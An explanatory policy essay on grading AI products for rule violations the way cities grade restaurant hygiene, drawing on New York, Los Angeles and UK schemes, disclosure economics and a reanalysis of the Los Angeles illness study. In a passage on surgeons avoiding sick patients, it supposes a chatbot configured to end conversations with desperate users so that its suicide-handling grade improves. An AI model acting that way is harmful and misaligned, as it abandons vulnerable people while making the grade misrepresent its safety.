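# Publishing AI products' rule violations the way cities publish restaurant hygiene grades: does it protect users?

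## Hygiene grades and what an AI version would look like

A hygiene grade card is a standard sign at a food business that shows the result of its last official inspection as a letter or a number. Los Angeles County made the cards well known. In November 1997 a local television station, KCBS, broadcast hidden-camera footage from restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants post their grades, according to the Transparency Policy Project's case study *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health*. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998 over the objections of the California Restaurant Association. Inspectors already scored kitchens before the rule, which put the results where customers would see them.

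An official body could check chatbots, companion apps or image generators against safety and transparency rules and publish the results, as cities do for restaurant hygiene. It is unclear whether this would reduce harm to users. Restaurants are the obvious place to look for evidence, since some cities have posted grades for almost thirty years. But hygiene grading schemes differ considerably, in ways that affect what an AI version could copy.

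### One restaurant in New York

New York City has required letter grades for restaurants since July 2010. Inspectors give points for violations, and a restaurant needs 13 or fewer for an A. Under the point system in the New York City Health Department's *How We Score and Grade*, a public health hazard, such as a contaminated food item, carries at least 7 points. A "critical" violation, such as a raw salad that was not properly washed, carries at least 5, and a "general" violation, such as unsanitised utensils, at least 2. More extensive problems bring more points, so four contaminated items would bring 10. A restaurant with all three violations at a regular inspection would get at least 14 points and miss an A.

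A restaurant with 14 points gets a score but no letter. With 13, the owner would have received an A at once, and the city would have waived the penalties from that visit. An inspector returns unannounced, at least a week later and typically within a month. If the second inspection results in 16 points, the restaurant gets a B. The owner receives two cards, one with the B and one that reads "grade pending", and may put either in the window until a hearing at the city's administrative tribunal. If the owner argues the case and the grade stands, the owner must post the B immediately, under the Rules of the City of New York. An owner who does not attend must post it on the day of the hearing.

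So for some weeks a passer-by may see no letter. If the second inspection had gone well, the window would show the same A as at a restaurant that passed the first time, but the city would inspect again sooner. According to the New York City Health Department's *Food Service Establishments*, inspectors return after 11 to 13 months if a restaurant passes at the first attempt, 5 to 7 months if it first scored between 14 and 27, and 3 to 5 months if it first scored 28 or more. Owners therefore have reasons to do well apart from what diners think of the sign.

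### Three scales

The best-known schemes count in different directions.

| Scheme | Public grades since | Counting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | January 1998 | Starts at 100 and loses points | A: 90–100; B: 80–89; C: 70–79; below 70: a card with the bare score |
| New York City | July 2010 | Starts at 0 and gains points | A: 0–13; B: 14–27; C: 28 or more |
| England, Wales and Northern Ireland | 2010 | Starts at 0 and gains up to 80 points | 5: 0–15; 4: 20; 3: 25–30; 2: 35–40; 1: 45–50; 0: over 50 |

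In Los Angeles County, the health officer posts the grade card in the front window, within five feet of the door if possible, according to the code text on eCode360. The card stays there until the next routine inspection. Inspectors come one to three times a year, depending on the food and the facility's record. According to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Restaurants and Markets Food Inspection Frequently Asked Questions*, an owner who dislikes the result can ask for one extra inspection in any twelve months, have a supervisor review the report, or go to an ombudsman. A facility that scores below 70 twice within twelve months may face closure.

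Each city in the county decides for itself whether to join. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Grading and Posting Requirements for Retail Food Facilities* lists the rule as taking effect in the City of Los Angeles in April 1998 and in Torrance only in May 2003, while San Marino and a few others never adopted it. This gave researchers a rare chance to compare neighbouring places with and without the cards at the same time.

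In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Food Standards Agency, the government's food safety body, runs a scheme with local councils that gives businesses a numerical rating. (Scotland has a separate scheme with only two results, pass and "improvement required".) A council officer scores how staff handle food, the condition of the building, and how the business manages and documents safety, with higher scores being worse. The rating depends on both the total and the worst of the three scores. In Cheltenham Borough Council's table, a business can hold a rating of 5 only if no area scores above 5. The limit is 10 for a rating of 4 or 3, 15 for a 2, and 20 for a 1.

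British owners can also respond to their ratings. If they appeal within 21 days, the council keeps the rating off the internet until it decides the appeal, according to the government guide *Appeal, explain or improve your food hygiene rating*. They can publish a written reply beside the rating at any time. Once they have made improvements, they can ask for a new inspection, usually for a fee, though the new rating may be lower. Food Safety News reported that 15 of 100 Welsh appeals in the year to November 2017 raised the rating and one lowered it.

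### Where adoption stands in 2026

Food businesses have had to display their hygiene ratings in Wales since November 2013 and in Northern Ireland since October 2016, according to The Caterer. Display is still voluntary in England. The Food Standards Agency sent covert auditors to 1,336 businesses in autumn 2025, and they found a rating sticker at 95% of businesses in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England.

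The English figure makes the scheme look better than it is, because businesses with poor ratings are the ones that leave the sticker off. In separate audit visits to 413 English businesses rated 0 to 2, only 71 had a sticker up, and only one of those stickers showed the current rating. Most of the others seemed to be left over from an earlier inspection.

The British government has moved slowly on compulsory display of hygiene grades. In November 2025 a health minister, Ashley Dalton, told Parliament that compulsory display in England would need primary legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Food*, 2025). Compulsory display in English premises, and online across the UK, is now among the intended outcomes of a wider reform of food regulation (Antcliffe, *Future of Food Regulation report to the FSA Board*, 2026). Officials plan to finish the detailed design in early 2027 and then consult the public.

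Hygiene ratings are still spreading to new places. Denmark and France use smiley faces (The Irish Times, 2025). Ireland's regulator, the Food Safety Authority of Ireland, was reported on 4 December 2026 to be recommending a national rating scheme, though Whitworth (2026), in *FSAI backs display of food hygiene ratings*, describes it as still years from operating. On the Isle of Man, inspectors will visit more than 300 cafés, restaurants, takeaways and pubs from early 2027 and publish ratings of 0 to 5 online, with display at the door optional (Isle of Man Today, 2026). The minister in charge, Clare Barber, had rejected such a scheme in November 2024 as impractical and possibly unfair to businesses. One objection was a shortage of qualified inspectors, and Manx Radio's *New food standards rating scheme launched* reports that a UK-based company will do the inspections.

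Top marks are common where a scheme has run for a while. In one Northern Irish district, Newry, Mourne and Down, 85% of premises hold the top rating of 5 and 98.4% hold at least a 3 (O'Hare, 2026, *85% of district food premises hold top hygiene rating*). That could reflect clean kitchens, an easy test, or both. It also means the rating mostly identifies a small group at the bottom.

### Four forms an AI version could take

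A regulator that wants the public to know about bad AI products has at least four options, and each has a counterpart in food.

The closest equivalent to the restaurant card is a rating, with a grade for every product inspectors examine, good or bad. Users could then compare two legal chatbots. Ratings are also the most expensive option. Los Angeles County carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003 to keep its grades current, and an AI regulator would have to repeat its tests whenever a company changed its product.

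A registry of non-compliance is a public list that names only the products or companies that have broken a rule. Ireland's food regulator does something similar by naming the businesses that receive closure orders, three of them in October 2026, as reported in The Irish Times' *Gnawed packaging and rodent droppings at pizza outlet* (2026). On the Isle of Man, a freedom-of-information request produced an unplanned, one-off list of eleven businesses that had scored a 1. A registry costs less than a rating, but a product's absence from it is hard to interpret, because the product may be sound or may never have been checked.

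The regulator could also order a notice inside the product. In Los Angeles County, when an inspector closes a restaurant, they post a sign on the entrance door giving the reasons, and it stays up until they let the place reopen. A chatbot's notice could appear on its opening screen or its app store page. This would be point-of-use display, which shows people the result where they decide whether to use the product. But AI products would have to display their results online, and few British food businesses do this. In 2025, 9% of businesses in England with their own website showed their hygiene rating on it. On Instagram the share rounded to zero. No law requires them to show it online, and it seems unlikely that a chatbot company would volunteer a bad result more readily than a takeaway does.

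A press notice is the cheapest of the four. The regulator announces a finding and relies on newspapers to report it, which they will do if the details are vivid enough. Gnawed packaging at a pizza outlet, for example, made a headline in Dublin. The business does not have to cooperate. But somebody who installs the app a month after the story runs may never hear of it.

With any of these, the regulator must also decide whom to name. A restaurant cooks and serves its own food, but AI products often involve both a provider, the company that makes the system, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it on or for other people. If a bank built its customer service chat on an AI company's model and then removed the line telling customers that they are talking to a machine, a bad grade for the model would punish the AI company for the bank's violation. The grade would also appear on every other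 product that uses the model.

### Breaking a rule and being dangerous

A grade could cover several kinds of rule, some of which the European Union and California have already enacted. A company might have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, protect minors (for instance by checking ages or handling talk of suicide in a set way), or report serious incidents to the authorities by a deadline. Some of these rules are easier to check than others. An inspector can see whether an app identifies itself as a machine just by opening it, but needs many long test conversations to judge how it treats a distressed fifteen-year-old. A missed incident report may come to light only in the company's own records.

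Non-compliance is a regulator's finding that a product or company has broken a legal rule. It does not measure how dangerous the product is, and in restaurant grading the two can differ considerably. In Los Angeles County, inspectors deduct 4 points for a major violation, which is one that poses an imminent health hazard, and 2 for a minor one, according to the county Department of Public Health's *Reference Guide for the Food Official Inspection Report*. Originally, a kitchen with two major violations and no other faults scored 92 and kept its A. Under the revision in the department's *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (2016), inspectors deduct 3 more points for two or more major violations, so the same kitchen now scores 89, a B, although nothing about its food has changed.

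The British caps can also have the opposite effect. A business can have perfect scores for food handling and its building but the worst possible score, 30, for managing and documenting safety. Its total would earn a 3, but the cap lowers the rating to 0. There is a case for this, since a kitchen that nobody manages may be clean only by luck, but diners see the same 0 that a filthy kitchen would get.

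AI rules would produce similar cases. A chatbot that leaves out the sentence "I am an AI" breaks a disclosure rule even if all its users know that it is one. Another chatbot may disclose this on every screen, and its developer may file incident reports on time, yet it may give terrible advice to someone in crisis. A registry of disclosure breaches would list only the first. How much this matters depends on whether the firms that ignore small rules are also the ones with dangerous products, which is plausible but would need evidence.

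The same distinction came up in Ireland, where the Food Safety Authority's scientific committee was asked whether ratings bring meaningful change in hygiene and compliance. According to the minutes, *Scientific Committee Meeting 10 February 2026* (2026), members thought the evidence on public health was worth citing but agreed that it need not appear in the conclusions, because the question had not mentioned health. Researchers still disagree about whether grading has reduced illness.

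### What it would mean to protect users

"Protects users" can be broken into three steps. The first is the user response, in which people see the result and avoid or leave the failing product. The second is the company response, in which the company improves the product because the result is public or soon will be. The third is a fall in harm to users.

Ratings can reduce harm if users switch to safer products or if companies fix their own, and either response is enough. If everyone leaves a badly rated companion app for a safer one, users are better off even though its maker has changed nothing. They are also better off if the maker fixes the app a week before the rating comes out, even if none of them ever reads it. A policy that fails to inform any consumers might therefore still work by putting pressure on companies.

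Users can switch products, and companies can make changes, without any reduction in harm. Users may move to a product that is no better or that no inspector has tested, and companies may fix what inspectors count rather than what harms users. In the Food Standards Agency's 2025 survey, at least 80% of businesses with a rating of 4 or less in each of the three countries said they were making changes to raise it. The two most common changes were better documentation and repairs to the premises. Repairs can keep mice out, but it is much less clear whether better documentation prevents illness.

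It is also hard to tell whether the posted grade causes any improvement that occurs. A New York owner who cleans up gets a better letter in the window, avoids fines and is inspected about half as often, and any of these could be the motive. An AI regulator that both published grades and levied fines would have the same trouble telling which had worked.

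## Theory: when publishing a bad result should protect people

Before 1998, diners in Los Angeles County could see a restaurant's bathroom but not its fridges, and inspectors' scores were not public. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a study of the county's grade cards, Jin and Leslie found that a restaurant's revenue in those years did not change when its score did, so owners who paid for better refrigeration or more careful staff earned nothing extra from customers.

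The general version of this problem comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. Owners know whether their car is a lemon, meaning a bad one, but buyers don't, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average quality of the cars left for sale falls. In Akerlof's numerical version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, so no cars sell.

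Restaurants survived without grade cards, partly because inspectors kept out the worst ones. But the milder part of Akerlof's argument still applies to them, because the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. A spotless kitchen slightly raises people's opinion of restaurants in general, and the dirty place next door benefits just as much.

Akerlof thought that guarantees, brand names, chains and licences could all reduce the problem. Jin and Leslie (2005), in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards*, found signs of this before the cards were introduced. Chain restaurants had better hygiene on average, since a chain has a reputation to protect. Franchisees did worse than branches that the chain owned, apparently because they benefited from the chain's reputation while doing less to protect it. Restaurants in areas with many tourists, who rarely come back,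 also had worse hygiene. Even with these incentives, only about a quarter of the county's restaurants would have earned an A.

Large AI companies also have reputations to protect. But this only pushes a company to prevent harm if customers can trace the harm to its product. That is hard even with food, because people who fall ill may not know which meal caused it. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that the advice was bad.

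### Why companies do not simply tell customers

A clean restaurant could publish its own inspection report. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that under certain conditions every seller, even a monopolist with a poor product, would disclose its product's quality without a law requiring it.

His example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know a box can hold up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows the actual number. The seller can be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later and demand their money back. If the label promises at least six, a sensible buyer assumes exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the label is blank, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number, however low it is.

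When several firms compete, the best one discloses its quality first to stand out. The second best then has a reason to follow, and so on until only the worst firm is silent. Economists call this unravelling. Dranove and Jin's (2010) review of the research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credits the result to Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published it in the same year. If unravelling always happened, compulsory hygiene grades would be unnecessary.

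Voluntary disclosure often fails in practice. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Mathios of American salad dressings, which found that before nutrition labels became compulsory, many producers of fattier dressings left the fat content off. The fattiest of these lost sales once they had to print it, so their customers apparently had not assumed the worst. Restaurants behave similarly. California law already required them to show the latest inspection report to any customer who asked, but Jin and Leslie cite a 2005 report from Napa that very few complied.

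Dranove and Jin list the conditions that unravelling needs, and several look doubtful for AI products. Buyers have to notice when a seller discloses nothing and conclude that its quality is poor, but many people do not know a rating exists, or believe their own hospital is above average whatever the figures show. Sellers also have to be able to prove their quality cheaply. Otherwise only those above some level of quality will disclose, and when cost is the only obstacle, a law that forces everyone to disclose wastes money.

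The seller also has to know how good the product is. An AI company may not have tested how its chatbot treats distressed teenagers, and a disclosure law could give it a reason not to find out. Matthews and Postlewaite made this argument in general terms in 1985, and Dranove and Jin illustrate it with a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all.

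Even firms with good products may prefer not to disclose their quality. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) showed that this can happen even when disclosure costs nothing, if customers want different things from a product. Information that lets customers compare products can make them more willing to switch, which forces firms to compete harder on price. Disclosure can also scare customers away from a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. The maker of the safest companion app might hesitate for the same reason, because customers who saw an advertisement promising the fewest harmful conversations about suicide would learn that such conversations happen.

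Voluntary certificates do not reliably fill the gap. Edelman found that websites with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one, because TRUSTe did little checking before issuing seals (summarised in Dranove and Jin).

So there is a reasonable case for a mandate, at least where customers do not penalize companies for withholding their results. Its form matters because a compulsory rating gives good companies something to show, unlike a registry of non-compliance, which names only the companies that fail.

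### Two ways for harm to fall

Suppose that a regulator does publish results. Let N be the number of people in a market, s the share of them who use a particular product, and r the yearly risk to each of its users. Total harm is N multiplied by the sum of s × r over all the products. After publication each share changes by Δs and each risk by Δr. Multiplying out (s + Δs) × (r + Δr) and subtracting the original s × r gives:

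change in harm = N × the sum over products of (Δs × r) + (s × Δr) + (Δs × Δr)

The user response, Δs × r, is the effect of people switching products while each product's risk stays the same. The company response, s × Δr, is the effect of products improving while nobody switches. The interaction term, Δs × Δr, corrects for people who leave a product that also improves, since they do not benefit from the improvement.

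The shares add up to one, so anyone who leaves a product moves to another option, and the effect on their safety depends on the difference in risk between the two. One of those options is to stop using such products, which carries its own risk. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about their symptoms may see a doctor instead, or may see nobody.

Jin and Leslie used a similar method to separate the causes of the fall in illness in Los Angeles. They tracked where customers went using sales records, and estimated how much illness would have fallen if customers had moved to cleaner restaurants but no kitchen had improved. They attributed any further fall to better hygiene.

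Users will respond to a bad result only if they see it, treat it as a reason to leave, and can switch. The second condition is easier to meet for restaurants than for many other products, since hardly anyone wants a dirty kitchen. Phillip Leslie, interviewed by Field (2005), doubted that a standard grade would work as well for health insurers, because some customers want the cheapest plan and others the best care. Some users might even prefer a chatbot with a poor safety grade if they thought the grade meant it refused fewer requests.

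In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and causes 2 incidents per 1,000 users a year, or 2,000 in total. A rival causes 1 per 1,000. The regulator publishes a bad grade for the first chatbot. Half of its users see the grade, 60% of those care, and 30% of those who care can switch. That leaves 9% of its users, or 90,000 people.

| What happens | Incidents among people who stay | Incidents among people who move | Total | Avoided |
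|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 9% of users move to the rival | 1,820 | 90 | 1,910 | 90 |
| The company cuts its risk by 10% | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Both | 1,638 | 90 | 1,728 | 272 |

Together, the two responses avoid 272 incidents rather than 290, because the 90,000 people who left don't benefit from the improvement, which would have spared them 18 incidents.

The modest fix prevents more than twice as many incidents as users leaving. A 4.5% cut in the product's risk would match the effect of their leaving. Even if better publicity made every user see the grade, 18% would move and avoid 180 incidents, still fewer than the fix would prevent. If every user also cared about the grade, the 30% who can switch would avoid 300. To prevent more than 300, a policy would have to make switching easier, for instance by letting people take their chat history with them.

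The figures are made up, and different ones could reverse the ranking. Moving to a rival with almost no risk would bring roughly twice the benefit, while moving to one with a risk of 3 per 1,000 would lead to 90 additional incidents instead of preventing 90.

The example also assumes that users who leave are as much at risk as those who stay, which may be too optimistic. Suppose that 100,000 especially vulnerable users account for half of the 2,000 incidents and that none of them leaves. If switching to the rival halves a user's risk, the same 90,000 departures now avoid only 50 incidents, while a fix that cuts everyone's risk by 10% still avoids 200.

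Nine per cent may also be too high. Jin and Sorensen, in research that Dranove and Jin review, estimated that published ratings led only 0.7% of retired federal employees in the United States to change their choice of health plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person whose choice it changed, but only $1.11 on average across everyone. At 0.7%, the invented grade would change the choices of 7,000 people and avoid 7 incidents. The effect may be larger for chatbots, because insurance is more tedious to change. Ratings had more influence on people choosing a plan for the first time, which suggests that a grade would influence new users more than people who already use an app every day.

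### When a company has a reason to fix the product

Jin and Leslie give a simple condition for restaurants: an owner may improve hygiene if the improvement costs less than the gain from extra demand. For a product that a regulator might or might not inspect, the condition becomes:

chance of a published bad grade × loss from that grade > cost of the fix

The loss is how much worse off the company is with the bad grade than with the grade it would get after the fix. In Los Angeles the difference between an A and a B was modest. Field reports that sales rose 5.7%, about $15,000 a year, at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, a difference of roughly $13,000 in annual sales and rather less in profit. The lost profit might be enough to pay for a new fridge but probably not a new kitchen.

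To continue the invented example, suppose the chatbot company earns $10 a year from each user, so it loses $900,000 if 90,000 leave. If the regulator has only a one in five chance of testing the product and publishing the result in a given year, the expected loss is $180,000. The company would pay for a fix that costs $150,000 a year but not one that costs $500,000, because it counts harm to users only to the extent that the harm affects its own loss. Yet the $500,000 fix would avoid 200 incidents at $2,500 each, which many people would consider cheap if the incidents were serious.

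A regulator can increase the pressure by inspecting more often or by making a bad grade more expensive. A company with a bad grade may lose customers, and a fine or a cancelled contract with a school or an employer would add to that loss.

Evidence from outside the restaurant trade is mixed on whether publicity alone improves performance. Bennear and Olmstead studied a rule that required larger water suppliers in Massachusetts to mail reports on contamination to their customers. According to Dranove and Jin, these suppliers cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. Few households can choose their water company, so the threat of losing customers can hardly explain the drop. By contrast, Hanushek and Raymond found that American state laws with consequences for schools raised test scores, while publishing report cards had no effect of its own. Mailed reports may embarrass utilities more than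 published report cards embarrass schools, but that is a guess.

The scale also affects incentives. Grades reward a company for crossing a threshold, so a Los Angeles restaurant with 89 points has a strong reason to gain one more, while one with 81 has much less reason to gain nine. A registry has only one threshold, so a company well within it gains nothing from the registry by improving further.

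### The argument over mandated disclosure

Supporters of disclosure tend to think it should be simple. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil favour what they call targeted transparency, which means giving people simple information when they are making a decision. Their model was the Los Angeles grade card, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

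Jin and Leslie defend the card on similar grounds, arguing that a card in the window reaches more people than an online database or a report on request, and that a letter is easier to interpret than a score. Research on other products gives this some support. Dranove and Jin report that General Motors employees responded to the overall ratings of health plans and ignored the specific measures. But people may also respond to the wrong simple number. When the American government rated private Medicare plans, enrolment followed the satisfaction scores rather than the more objective measures of quality.

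The best-known opponents of disclosure are two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who call it a "spectacular failure", as quoted by Ho and colleagues. They think it works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them properly, and ordinary people read, understand and use them, on top of all the other notices they receive. The invented example has the same weakness, since multiplying three fairly ordinary percentages left only 9% of users.

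This is a strong objection to any policy that relies on users to respond. It is weaker against policies that rely on companies to respond, because that does not require a large audience. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves once described the Los Angeles cards as an effective "emblem of simplification". Still, a company has little to fear from its grade if it is confident that nobody important will read it.

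A regulator that can measure a danger well enough to grade it might instead order companies to remove it. An order seems better when the danger is clear and the remedy is known. Disclosure makes more sense when customers reasonably want different levels of protection, or when officials cannot yet say what the minimum should be. Disclosure can also be a step towards an order. The United States required disclosure of cars' rollover risk under a law passed in 2000, and Dranove and Jin credit this with encouraging the minimum standards that followed in 2005.

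### When the grade improves and safety does not

If a grade covers only some of a product's qualities, the company may take effort away from the rest. Lu found this pattern in American nursing homes after the government began to publish some of the quality data it collected. As Dranove and Jin describe the results, the published measures barely improved, the unpublished ones got worse, and the homes showed no sign of having put more resources into care.

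A company can also improve its results by turning away difficult customers. The classic case is coronary bypass surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for the operation in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, the year Pennsylvania published both. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might still avoid the sickest. A doctor can see things about a patient that the state's formula leaves out. Weak surgeons do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so easy cases hide their weakness. And each surgeon operates on so few patients that a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, even if the formula is fair on average. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had made them more selective.

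Dranove and colleagues measured the effect on elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 using a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. Their main analysis followed everyone admitted to a hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack.

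In the two states with report cards, bypass operations became more common, but only among healthier patients. Sicker patients did considerably worse. The share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, compared with a typical rate of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also rose. Yet deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among patients who had the operation, so the policy would have looked like a success on the published measure alone.

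The study covers at most the first four years, and by its own account the long-run effects could be better, for instance if weak surgeons stopped operating and others improved their skills. It also found a benefit: more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. It recommends reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation, which makes it much harder to improve the figures by refusing patients.

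A company could improve its chatbot's grade in the same way. If a regulator graded how the chatbot handles conversations about suicide, the company could set it to end any conversation in which the user sounds desperate. The grade would go up, but the people who most needed a careful answer would get none. As with the surgeons, the remedy would be to count what happened to everyone who raised the subject, including those the chatbot turned away. Hospitals have a record of every patient they admit with a heart attack, but an AI regulator would probably need the company's logs to make this count.

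## Studies of illness after grading: Los Angeles, New York and Britain

The most direct test of a grading scheme is to count how many people fall ill before and after it begins. Early counts looked encouraging. Vegeris (2015), in *The Food Hygiene Rating Scheme and the Food Hygiene Information Scheme*, mentions a 14% drop in salmonella cases in New York City during the first 18 months of letter grades, and a five-year decline in foodborne illness in Toronto around the time the city began publishing inspection results. (Salmonella is a bacterium that people often catch from eggs or poultry.)

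A count like this can show that illness fell, but not why. Recorded illness also varies with the season, outbreaks, changes on farms, and how hard officials look for cases. Governments tend to act after a scandal or a bad year, and a better year often follows a bad one whatever they do. An AI registry would be just as hard to judge this way. Companies release new models every few months, so if complaints about chatbots fell in the registry's first year, the new models might be the reason.

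Researchers therefore look for a comparison group, as the difference-in-differences study of heart patients did. The method works only if both places would have changed by the same amount without the policy, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers cannot observe this, so they usually check whether the two places changed by similar amounts in the years before the policy.

Small numbers make it harder to detect whether grading reduces illness. Jin and Leslie counted between 309 and 431 people a year hospitalized with foodborne illness in Los Angeles County from 1995 to 1999. A 20% cut would spare roughly 60 to 90 of them, and a single outbreak can change the count by more than that. Ho and colleagues point out that in 2014 one salmonella outbreak at Foster Farms, a poultry company, made 490 Californians ill and put 38% of them in hospital.

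### Los Angeles: the 20% finding

Jin and Leslie matched the county's inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with the sales tax records of 13,544 restaurants, and added data on hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999. They reported that grade cards raised inspection scores, increased revenue for restaurants with an A, and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness.

The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years studied, but the county changed its scoring rules twice in that time. In July 1997 it stopped scoring restaurants on the inspector's overall impression, which alone added about 8 points. After allowing for both changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. The gain was 3.9% in cities that left display optional.

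Where display was compulsory, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, and restaurants with a C earned about 1% less than before the cards. In the cities where display was optional, the grades made no clear difference to revenue. Jin and Leslie suspect that customers there thought display was compulsory and took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not come yet. Under a voluntary AI rating, a chatbot company could likewise hide a poor result if users assumed that nobody had tested the product.

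The higher scores did not prove that kitchens were cleaner. After Los Angeles County introduced the cards, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed the grade. Inspectors could not influence hospital admissions, so the case that kitchens were cleaner depended heavily on that measure.

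In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also looked at admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food, in case Los Angeles hospitals were admitting fewer people in general. These admissions rose 2.9% in the county.

The full design takes a difference between differences. Let F be the average logarithm of admissions for foodborne illness and D the same figure for other digestive disorders. Then:

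effect on foodborne illness = (F after − F before, in Los Angeles) − (F after − F before, in the rest of California)

effect on other disorders = (D after − D before, in Los Angeles) − (D after − D before, in the rest of California)

effect of grading = effect on foodborne illness − effect on other disorders

The last line is called a triple difference. A general fall in hospital use in Los Angeles would affect both kinds of illness, so the subtraction removes it.

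Jin and Leslie used a regression similar to this design and estimated that compulsory grade cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They concluded that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so kitchens must have improved. Their estimates also implied that meals at home had become safer by about as much as restaurant meals, which they attributed to supermarkets having also received grade cards.

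The 20% figure became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Ho and colleagues identified 44 jurisdictions in seven countries that had debated restaurant disclosure since 2003, and found that people cited the Los Angeles evidence in 61% of the debates. The health officer of Hamilton, Ontario, one of the few sceptics, said of officials in Los Angeles, "They're not going to tell you it's a dud."

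### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues also believed the figure at first. They were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County, and assumed a 20% effect when they calculated how large the trial had to be. But hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even an effect of that size would be hard to detect in a trial. They went back to Los Angeles to find out why the effect had been so easy to see there.

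They first reproduced the original result from the original years. Then they extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the foodborne illness reports that California law requires from doctors and laboratories. Those reports covered 1990 to 2015, with salmonella reports going back to 1964. They include many more cases than the hospital records. In Los Angeles in the late 1990s, about 213 people a year went to hospital with salmonella, while laboratories confirmed about 1,701 cases.

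The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit southern California in the years before grading. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and cases fell for the rest of the decade. Northern California had no such outbreak. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so they saw the decline but not the peak, and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, which had largely escaped the outbreak.

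Orange County, next door to Los Angeles, had the outbreak and did not grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues give the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in each:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

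From 1997 to 1998 the rate fell by 3.9 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and by 8.3 in Orange County. A difference-in-differences estimate from those two years would suggest that grade cards caused 4.4 extra cases per 100,000. That is implausible, and the counties' rates were almost equal again by 1999, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of comparison county.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original analysis to the other southern California counties as if those counties had adopted grade cards on a timetable like that of Los Angeles. None had changed its grading policy in these years, although San Diego and Riverside had been grading restaurants for decades. For Los Angeles, their version of the original model estimated that hospital admissions fell by about 27% under compulsory display and 24% under optional display. For the other counties,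 it estimated falls of about 24% and 27% respectively.

The outbreak also suggests another explanation for the result about meals at home. Safer eggs would reduce illness from both home cooking and restaurant food, the pattern that Jin and Leslie attributed to cleaner supermarkets and kitchens.

### The missing interaction term

Jin and Leslie's regression also had a fault. It allowed foodborne illness and other digestive disorders to follow different trends in Los Angeles, but gave them a single shared trend everywhere else. In the late 1990s, foodborne illness was falling and other digestive disorders were rising, both in Los Angeles and elsewhere. The shared trend was roughly the average of the two, so it understated the fall in foodborne illness outside Los Angeles and made an ordinary fall in Los Angeles look exceptional.

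The solution is to add an interaction term, a variable that lets foodborne illness have its own trend after 1998 in the comparison area too. Ho and colleagues show the effect of adding it when the comparison area is the rest of southern California. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions from 1995–1997 to 1998–1999, and small discrepancies in the sums are due to rounding.

| | Original model | With the missing term |
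|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness, Los Angeles | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Foodborne illness, southern California | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Difference | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Other disorders, Los Angeles | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Other disorders, southern California | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Difference | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Estimated effect of grading | −0.28 | +0.02 |

An effect of −0.28 means a fall of about 24%. But foodborne admissions fell by the same amount in Los Angeles and in its neighbours, so the estimate drops to almost nothing once the model can fit the neighbours' data properly. The original model also understated uncertainty. It produced a significant effect in 22% to 51% of simulations with no true effect, depending on the years covered, when the rate should have been 5%.
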